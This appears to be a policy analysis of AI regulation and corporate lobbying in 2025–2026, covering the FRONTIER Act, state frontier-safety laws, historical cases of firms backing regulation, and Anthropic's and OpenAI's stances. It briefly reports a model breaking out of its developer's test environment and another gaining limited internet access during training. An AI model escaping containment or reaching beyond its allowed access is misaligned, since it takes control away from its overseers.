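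The industry's interest in preemption makes sense given how active the states are. They introduced well over a thousand AI bills in 2025 (The Next Web, *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms*, 2026), and more than 100 became law in 38 states (Shaw, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, 2026). Very roughly one in ten passed, compared with about one in a hundred of the energy bills that Kang followed through Congress. Most of the new state laws concern issues like deepfakes and hiring rather than frontier safety. The White House tried to trade preemption for federal online-safety rules, but had no deal by July 2026.

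### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, joined by two more members from each party. The draft came just after an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois had also just passed a frontier safety bill.

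The draft combined safety requirements for developers with preemption of state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and face penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They would also have to undergo an outside audit every six months. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, but could still regulate how people use the models. Trahan's office listed laws that would be preempted, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

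The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for large technology companies, praised the draft and called for federal legislation that preempts state law. The safety groups opposed preemption. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it would turn the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum. ARI was already running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk but argued that the draft offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

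A few days before the release, the trade association's nonprofit arm had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. They met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies, as Shaw reported for the news site Sludge. The aides included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force.

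The trip is unlikely to have changed much of the bill's text, though the timing looks suspicious. Shaw's headline describes the travelers as staff drafting the bill, and the sponsors released it four days after the aides got back. But the file of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) carries a stamp from the morning of June 2, two days after the return, and two days is too short to write 269 pages of legislation. The trip could have mattered more for amendments, since those aides would advise on them. Researchers could test this by comparing the changes those offices sought with the changes sought by similar offices that sent nobody.

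### The FRONTIER Act

In late July the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They had spent seven weeks taking comments, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) shows how much had changed.

**Preemption became narrower.** The draft would have displaced state laws on developing AI models in general. The bill would displace only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier models, not laws on child safety or the use of AI. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. It also describes a ban on "new" state obligations, which a court might or might not apply to laws already in force. It mentions no three-year limit, so the preemption may last longer than under the draft.

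**Spending partly replaced revenue as the test of size.** To count as a large developer, a company now needs only $50 million in revenue, but it must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The bill covers a company that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI, which the June draft would have missed. A company that earns $600 million and has spent $800 million would escape most of the duties it faced under the draft. The change makes sense because spending is a better guide than revenue to who can build a dangerous model. But a regulator could raise these thresholds by rule, and the summary mentions no power to lower them.

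**The number of audits fell from two a year to one, with additional checks for the biggest companies.** A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed verification organization to assess its safety measures continuously. The organization may look at unredacted records at any time. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

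The Commerce Secretary gained the power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one. The penalty for violating a suspension order was up to $10 million per violation per day.

The changes to preemption went against the industry's main request. Those who had asked for a narrower version were mostly safety and consumer groups, so their lobbying explains the changes better than the companies' lobbying does. Party politics explains them equally well, because Trahan needed the support of other Democrats, who had rejected the draft. The two explanations are hard to separate, since ARI ran its advertisements to influence those politics.

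Other details favor developers. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very profitable model could pass with a higher risk than a less useful one. Each developer would hire its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient, although the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers are independent. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency power. Developers had a clear reason to want that limit after June, when export controls took Anthropic's models offline. But lawyers in Congress could have written it without being asked, to give companies a fair hearing.

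The June draft included whistleblower protections, but the bill's nine sections do not. The reason may be committee rules rather than lobbying. The sponsors built the bill from the parts of the draft that fall under the Commerce Department, and employment protections normally go to a different committee. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, because the bill's preemption provision does not mention them.

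### Did the objections improve the bills?

Industry lobbyists often argue that their objections make laws better, and they were right about some parts of SB 1047. An early version of the bill covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. As training became cheaper, that definition would have covered models from small companies and university projects. Adding a $100 million cost threshold fixed the problem. The bill's "reasonable assurance" standard was also flawed, because nobody knew how to demonstrate that a model could not cause serious harm.

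The FRONTIER Act has the best evidence of improvement, because former critics said it had improved. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the bill. In another press release on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still asked for changes. In the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates but did not mention companies. This evidence supports the value of consultation in general more than the value of industry objections.

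ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) recommends changes to the bill, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who helped introduce it, called it "not perfect."

One way to judge an objection is by whether the resulting change lowers costs without reducing protection. Excluding university projects from SB 1047 meets this test. Cutting New York's fines by 90 percent does not, unless the original fines would have driven useful companies away, and there is little sign of that when developers spend billions on training. Removing audits from SB 53 saved companies money but eliminated the only outside check on their published promises. Supporters can argue that this was worth doing to avoid a second veto, and they may be right, but it did not improve the law's design.

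### The gaps in this record

There are fewer than ten cases here, and they influenced one another. The technology also changed while legislators were working. When Wiener introduced SB 1047, hardly any model had used 10²⁶ operations, and catastrophic risks sounded speculative to many people. In July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin could point to a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week. If the FRONTIER Act is stricter than SB 53 on audits and fines, better evidence of danger could explain the difference, even if companies had as much influence as before or more.

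We also know much more about what companies said in public than about what they asked for in meetings. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, conducted much of the Senate's work on AI in private sessions. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call this a consequential mistake. They had objected to Schumer's plan at the time, so they are not neutral, but closed sessions do make research harder. These led to no frontier safety law, and outsiders cannot tell whether companies talked senators out of one or senators never agreed on what to do.

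It is even harder to tell whether lobbying affected the fate of the licensing agency that Altman proposed. If legislators quietly dropped such ideas because they expected companies to fight them, lobbying may have had its largest effect on bills that nobody wrote. But legislators may have dropped them only because licensing seemed slow or unworkable, in which case lobbying had no effect on those unwritten bills.

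### The end of this Congress and the start of the next

House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On September 16, the House did pass a bill about who pays for the electricity that data centers use. Some Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the next recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless Congress passes it by January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

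Democrats will then control both chambers and are already arguing about what to do. On November 19 Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a plan for the first day. Hickenlooper (2026) wants policies that support outside evaluation of AI models, and suggests creating a select committee on AI and considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human direction. According to Giella (2026), Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations and legal liability for developers. Liability would go further than the FRONTIER Act and revive an idea that California and New York gave up.

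Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a bill that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. If Democrats end up with 56 Senate seats, they will need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Hashim also expects companies to soften their opposition to avoid angering the new majority. President Trump would still have to sign the bill, which Hashim admits is uncertain.

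Voters may push in the same direction. More than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cite. That would make the issue much more important to voters than the summer polls suggested, but the question grouped AI and data centers together.

Researchers can compare the next bill with the FRONTIER Act. As with agency rules, they should record each group's requests, the cost estimates and the votes the sponsors still need before the text changes. If outside audits are then cut between the first draft and the signed law, as they were in California, researchers could check whether cutting them won the sponsors any votes or saved any public money. If it did neither, lobbying would be a much more convincing explanation than it is for most of the changes so far.

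## When some firms in an industry ask to be regulated

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while trade groups for the big technology companies opposed it. Other industries have split in the same way, and the firms that favor regulation are not always a small minority. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2026) estimates that listed US firms spend an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 lobbying for it, so about 42 percent of the money favors regulation. The opponents have more carbon-intensive businesses and the supporters have more green inventions, which suggests that both sides mostly follow their commercial interests.

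### Four reasons to support a rule

A firm may ask to be regulated because its leaders think the rule is right. Or they may expect to comply more cheaply than their rivals, prefer one federal rule to many state ones, or hope that a mild law will head off a harsher one. Each reason should lead the firm to behave somewhat differently.

| Reason for support | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Conviction | The firm keeps supporting the rule when this costs it money or the rule has little chance, and follows it before it has to |
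| Lower costs than rivals | The firm asks for duties it already meets and opposes exemptions for rivals |
| One rule in place of many | The firm supports a federal rule only if it overrides state laws |
| A milder law than the one feared | Support starts when a harsher law looks likely and fades when that threat passes |

These tests are hard to apply, partly because conviction can create a commercial interest. If founders who worry about a danger spend years building safety tests, a law that requires such tests will cost their company less than it costs others. The company then has a financial reason to support the law, but only because its founders were worried about the danger.

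In *How foes become allies*, Vormedal and Meckling (2023) applied two of these tests to three decades of US climate politics. They used each firm's assets to work out whether it stood to gain from a policy, then checked whether it took the same position in different settings and as politics changed. They call support "sincere" when it fits the firm's material interests and "strategic" when the firm is only adapting to political pressure. These categories don't account for conviction, since a company that supported a costly rule on principle would count as strategic. But the second test can still help identify conviction, because a firm that acts on principle should keep its position when politics changes.

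Carmakers had long fought tighter fuel economy standards, but in 2011 they publicly supported a target of 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025. At the time, they still depended on gasoline engines, two of them had recently needed government bailouts, and California was threatening to write its own stricter rules. Days after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, their trade group asked the incoming administration to revisit the standards.

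### When a rule costs rivals more

A rule that raises a firm's costs can also raise its profits, if it hurts a competitor enough. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, shows when this happens with a model of two firms that sell the same product. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If the firms have no costs apart from the rule, each one's profit is

profit = (a + r − 2k)² / 9

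- a is the price at which nobody would buy the product.
- k is what the rule adds to the firm's own cost per unit.
- r is what the rule adds to its rival's cost per unit.

The rule increases a firm's profit only if r is more than twice k. Suppose a is 100, so that each firm earns about 1,111 without the rule. If the rule adds 5 to one firm's unit cost and 15 to the other's, the first firm's profit rises to 1,225 and the second's falls to 625. The price rises from 33 to 40, so customers pay for part of the first firm's gain. If the rule instead adds 10 and 15, the first firm's profit falls to 1,003, even though its costs rise less than its rival's. A small cost advantage is therefore not enough to make a firm want regulation.

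Foreign competitors that a rule does not cover make it harder for a domestic firm to gain from the rule. With two domestic firms and two such foreign firms, a domestic firm gains only if the rule costs it less than a quarter of what it costs its domestic rival.

The aluminum industry illustrates this. Alcoa supported the Waxman–Markey climate bill. Long-term contracts supplied nearly 70 percent of its smelting with hydroelectric power. Its competitor Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico. Noranda's only smelter bought its power from a utility that burned mostly coal.

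Kennard tested the theory on listed US companies, counting a firm as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying on the bill and publicly endorsed it. Firms were more likely to support the bill when more of their competitors were in areas that relied on coal power or had coal reserves. A one-standard-deviation increase in either measure was associated with a rise of about 70 percent in the chance of support, but so few firms supported the bill that this is a rise of well under one percentage point. How much a firm's own area relied on coal made no clear difference. Kennard calls the results purely correlational, and the location of a firm's competitors is a rough measure of what the bill would have cost them.

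Legislators can try to win over opponents with concessions, and Meng and Rode found that more free permits for the likely losers would have helped Waxman–Markey. In Kennard's model, however, helping the high-cost firm can hurt a rule's chances, because it shrinks the advantage that made the low-cost firm lobby for the rule. An AI bill that exempts the developers who complain most could therefore lose the support of those who had already paid to comply.

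Most duties in current AI safety laws would not shift much business between large developers. Writing a safety plan costs about the same whether a company has a million customers or a billion, so it does not raise the cost of serving each additional customer. A developer would gain far more from a required audit that delayed a rival's release by two months. If developers support rules mainly to hurt rivals, they should care most about such delays and about rules for models that anyone can download.

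### Who lobbies alone and who uses a trade group

Electric utilities are useful to study because their fuels show fairly well which of them would gain from a limit on carbon. *Electric utilities and American climate policy* (Kim, Urpelainen and Yang, 2015) compares utilities' fuels with their lobbying on the main climate bills of 2009 and 2010. Users of renewable energy and natural gas, the likely winners, were much more likely than coal users to lobby individually, and they sought specific benefits for themselves. Coal users, the likely losers, worked through trade associations to stop legislation altogether.

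Kim, Urpelainen and Yang (2014) list 1,655 utilities in their supporting information, only about 5 percent of which lobbied on the Waxman–Markey bill. Utilities that produced more power from renewables or gas tended to lobby more on all four bills they examined. Coal output was not associated with more lobbying once they accounted for the utilities' other sources of power. They had to infer each utility's position from its fuels.

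If the firms that regulation would hurt lobby mostly through associations, counting the companies that speak for themselves will make the industry look more supportive of regulation than it is. The fight over SB 53 followed this pattern. A developer's own statements are therefore incomplete evidence of its position unless we also know what its associations ask for.

Local firms may influence legislators without lobbying. *Who Governs Climate Change?* found that House members were less likely to support Waxman–Markey if their districts had more carbon-intensive firms, and more likely to support it if their districts had more clean-technology firms. Conservative members responded more strongly. Frontier AI developers employ most of their staff in a few cities, so neither side can expect much influence of this kind. Data centers are spread more widely, but their owners have little reason to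 care about model testing.

### DuPont and the ozone treaty

DuPont was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont resisted regulation for most of the next decade. In 1986 it publicly supported an international limit, and in 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required producers to halve their output by about the end of the century.

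Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, found evidence for all four reasons in the table. DuPont's own scientists concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and senior managers accepted their advice to cap production. But CFCs had also become barely profitable. Substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and fewer companies had the skill to make them. DuPont had stopped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs.

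A treaty would also bind DuPont's foreign rivals. When the United States restricted aerosols on its own in the 1970s, American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. DuPont's environmental manager believed strict US rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. The company wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the Environmental Protection Agency wanted 10.

All four reasons favored the same outcome, so we cannot tell from the history which one was decisive. Profit alone does not explain the timing, because European producers had the same long-term interest in selling substitutes but came to support regulation later. They had not lost their aerosol business and did not face the same threat of regulation at home.

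DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, after what the business school INSEAD (2026) describes as nearly two decades of evasion. Governments tightened the treaty several times, and it has ended 99 percent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

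It is less certain whether DuPont gained as much as it hoped. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and committed over $75 million more in 1988 and 1989. The company expected to start selling a leading substitute several months before its British rival ICI. Smaller producers could not afford such research, so the treaty probably strengthened DuPont's position. But a head start does not show that DuPont profited, and governments later restricted many of the substitutes because they damaged the ozone layer or warmed the climate.

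### The companies behind cap and trade

The US Climate Action Partnership was a coalition of companies and environmental groups whose draft became the model for Waxman–Markey. By Vormedal and Meckling's tests, its corporate members had different motives. Exelon produced over 90 percent of its electricity from nuclear power and expected a net gain equal to 36 percent of its operating income. PG&E, which had no coal plants, expected a gain of 8 percent. Both quit the US Chamber of Commerce over its opposition to climate rules, so each took the same side in every venue.

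Duke Energy got nearly 70 percent of its power from coal. BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips sold oil and stayed in a trade association that worked against the bill. These companies supported cap and trade only if most permits were free. Duke's chief executive compared climate politics to a parade and said a company could "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours." The companies had good reason to expect something worse, since the Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate greenhouse gases without a new law.

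BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the coalition in February 2010, when the bill was in serious trouble in the Senate, as we would expect of companies that joined out of fear of a harsher rule. Exelon and PG&E expected to gain from the bill, but the coal and oil companies expected it to cost them money, so some of its corporate supporters may have been content to see it fail.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

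Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, helped persuade the Supreme Court in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power over tobacco. It then spent much of the next decade asking Congress to grant that power. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which Congress passed in June 2009, let the FDA set product standards, restrict advertising and review new products before sale. It did not let the agency ban cigarettes or require manufacturers to remove all their nicotine.

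Philip Morris's main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, arguing that limits on advertising and new products would protect whichever brand was already ahead. Critics nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied Philip Morris's internal documents and found that the company also hoped regulation would make it look responsible and improve its position in lawsuits. The documents are better evidence of its motives than its public statements, because its managers did not write them to persuade legislators.

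Philip Morris got its law, but there is little sign that the law took customers from its rivals. Marlboro's market share stayed at a little over 40 percent for years afterward. Congress exempted menthol when it banned other cigarette flavors, which helped Lorillard, the maker of the leading menthol brand, at least as much as it helped Philip Morris. Shares in both Reynolds and Philip Morris's parent company rose strongly in the following years. Philip Morris might have lost market share without the law, however.

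| Supporter | Likely reasons | Did the rule pass? | Did the firm gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | all four | yes | probably, through a head start in substitutes |
| Exelon and PG&E | lower costs than rivals | no | no |
| Duke and the oil companies | fear of harsher rules | no | they avoided the costs of the law |
| Philip Morris | reputation, lawsuits, protecting its lead | yes | it kept its lead but did not clearly extend it |

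None of these firms seems to have suffered politically for supporting regulation. But these cases are not a fair sample. Historians remember them because a large company took an unusual position, and would more easily overlook a firm that asked for rules and went bankrupt.

The tobacco and ozone laws also show that a rule can be good even when firms support it for selfish reasons. Many health groups supported the tobacco law too, and the ozone treaty is among the most successful environmental agreements. A firm's motive matters less to the public than whether its support changed the rule, for instance by adding years to a deadline.

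### Whether voluntary measures weaken support for laws

A firm can also restrain itself and hope that nobody asks for a law at all, instead of asking for a mild one. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people how much they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary program and asked again. The program was either demanding (containers with 70 percent recycled material) or modest (30 percent), and either all companies or half of them took part.

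Even modest programs reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, and how many companies joined mattered more than how demanding the program was. In simulations based on the results, described in Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 percent when all adopted a modest program, and 4 percent when all adopted a demanding one. Demanding programs that only some companies joined made little difference.

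These effects are probably larger than they would be in politics, because the people in the experiments heard about a program once, from a neutral source, and nobody told them it was inadequate. Malhotra's own example of the e-cigarette maker JUUL also suggests that the effects are weaker in practice. JUUL stopped selling sweet flavors in stores to prevent stricter rules, but in 2020 the FDA ordered most flavored cartridges off the market anyway. In AI, seven leading companies made voluntary safety pledges at the White House in July 2023, and California's first frontier bill followed within a year.

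The finding about participation still suggests that a developer trying to prevent legislation would gain little by adopting strict safety rules on its own, and much more by getting every competitor to sign a weak pledge. Anthropic's safety policy is therefore hard to explain as an attempt to prevent legislation, although it could help the company recruit staff, win customers or shape the law that eventually passes.

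### Has Anthropic lost out?

A firm that supports regulation could lose out politically if it fails to get the policies it wants, if the government singles it out for punishment, or if it loses business. Anthropic's record differs on each of these.

Anthropic has done fairly well on policy. The states it supported have frontier safety laws, and Congress has not overridden them. But it is hard to give the company much credit. The Washington Examiner attributes its victories partly to an expensive team of lobbyists from both parties, yet Anthropic spent only a little over $5 million on federal lobbying from 2023 through 2025, less than Meta spends in a typical quarter. Republican governors and state attorneys general did more to stop the moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic also gave millions to Public First's nonprofit arm, and the network's largest campaign, for Alex Bores, failed. Democrats'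 victory in November improved the prospects for safety legislation, but mostly for reasons unrelated to that money.

The government has treated Anthropic much worse. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic then asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

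Two courts, applying different laws, have reached different conclusions about the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The rulings do not strictly contradict each other, because the government can have a plausible security argument under one law and an unlawful motive under another.

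The dispute began over the terms of a contract, not over legislation. A company that insisted on the same terms but had no opinion on SB 53 would probably have lost the contract too, though it is less clear that the Pentagon would have labeled it a security risk. Relations were already poor, because in late 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of manipulating regulation. The California ruling is the best evidence that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, but the speech at issue was mainly the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's position. Anthropic's support for safety rules may have made the punishment harsher.

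The export controls have an even weaker connection to Anthropic's support for regulation. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they did not return until July 1. Axios reported that OpenAI, whose politics were quite different, also faced government delays to its latest model, which suggests that officials were concerned about what the models could do. But officials only asked OpenAI to limit its release, rather than forcing it to. They may have treated Anthropic more harshly because it had publicly warned in April about its models' hacking ability. If that warning contributed to the order, Anthropic was harmed by disclosing a danger, which would give other developers a reason to disclose less.

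There is little sign of lasting commercial damage to Anthropic. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. The designation could cost it more than the contract if military suppliers also stop using Claude. The dispute also brought publicity, and Claude briefly became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. By November Anthropic was selling some of the most capable models available and preparing to list its shares. We cannot tell how it would have done without its position on regulation, which may have attracted some customers and employees and put off others.

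These setbacks resulted more from the developer's refusal to give one powerful customer what it wanted, and from its building very capable models, than from its endorsing laws. That distinction would matter to another developer deciding whether to support the next safety bill, but it would matter less if officials treat contract terms, public warnings and support for regulation alike as signs of disloyalty.

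### Accusations from both sides

Sacks wrote that Anthropic "is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups. The accusation is worth testing, since Philip Morris shows that a market leader can seek regulation for its own benefit. If Anthropic wanted to keep out new competitors, it should have favored laws that impose heavy fixed costs on small companies. But SB 53's revenue threshold exempts most startups from its main duties. The law also mostly requires what OpenAI and Google were already doing, so it gives Anthropic no large cost advantage over them.

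The accusation that Anthropic seeks regulation to gain an advantage over competitors is more plausible for chips. The company lobbies on export controls, and strict limits on the sale of advanced chips to China would hold back Chinese competitors with little harm to American developers. Anthropic presents this as a matter of national security and safety. Either motive would lead to the same lobbying, so we can't infer the motive from the lobbying.

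Other critics say that Anthropic is not cautious enough. On November 18, 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called it "not a safe AI company." The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Its organizers also cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop commitments to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

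Anthropic has long answered this kind of criticism by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front than to leave the field to others. It defended the February change on similar grounds, saying that a pause by one company would do little good if its competitors carried on. This is a coherent reason to want binding rules, because a law can make every company stop at once. But the same argument would justify almost any risk that a competitor is willing to take. A company that sincerely makes this argument should be willing to accept strict limits that also bind its competitors, and legislators can test its sincerity by proposing such limits.

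Sacks and the statement's organizers cannot both be entirely right. Anthropic's race to build self-improving AI is not especially alarming if the company invented the danger to gain an advantage. If the danger is real, its warnings are not fear-mongering, though the company might still profit from the rules it proposes. Its support for regulation has angered opponents of regulation without earning the trust of many people who want more of it.

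### OpenAI's changes of position

OpenAI's position on regulation has shifted back and forth. It asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, opposed California's first safety bill in 2024 and supported overriding state laws in 2025. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web, Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

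These changes look strategic by Vormedal and Meckling's second test. OpenAI asked for licensing when regulation seemed likely, opposed binding rules when the government was hostile to them, and proposed limits less than a month after Democrats won Congress. Brockman had also been one of the largest donors to the super PAC that campaigned for light regulation. But the evidence about AI changed over the same period, so OpenAI may also have had good reasons to change its position. In September it had paused training of its most capable models for eleven days after one of them gained limited internet access.

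The proposal's details are a better guide to its effect than its timing is. An agreement among all the leading developers is the kind of voluntary program that most reduced support for laws in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, even when it demanded little. If developers signed one early in 2027, some members of Congress might conclude that a testing law was no longer urgent. But the agreement could also make a law easier to pass by showing that limits are workable. In either case, competitors who agree to hold back their products may need Congress's permission under antitrust law.

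Much would depend on how developers measured the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing his company's own figures and offering to work together, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. Kaplan may well be right on the technical points, but each company has an interest in a measure that favors its own models, so an outside body should choose it.

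OpenAI's more cautious approach to regulation has not clearly served it better than Anthropic's. It avoided a designation like the Pentagon's, but it failed to get Congress to override state laws and faced both delays to its own model and a staff revolt over Brockman's political donations.

### What would separate the explanations

Developers will probably support duties that they already meet and resist those that would change what they build or when they release it. Chris Van Hollen's plan, which includes legal liability for developers, should provide a good test in the next Congress. If Anthropic or OpenAI endorsed strict liability for itself without asking for preemption in return, that would be better evidence of conviction than anything either has supported so far. If Anthropic stopped supporting binding rules once they threatened its release dates, that would strengthen the explanation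 that it had supported them because its compliance costs were low.

Developers will probably also face little punishment just for supporting safety rules. This prediction would be wrong if other developers endorsed a federal testing bill and then lost contracts or faced special restrictions, despite having no dispute with the government over how it used their models. It would be hard to test if no other developer endorsed such a bill. Kennard's model implies that firms that would gain from a rule may still stay silent when the government is hostile, because they are unlikely to succeed. The shortage of corporate supporters under President Trump could therefore reflect fear, a low chance of success or real opposition. Researchers would have a chance to find out which under a friendlier president.
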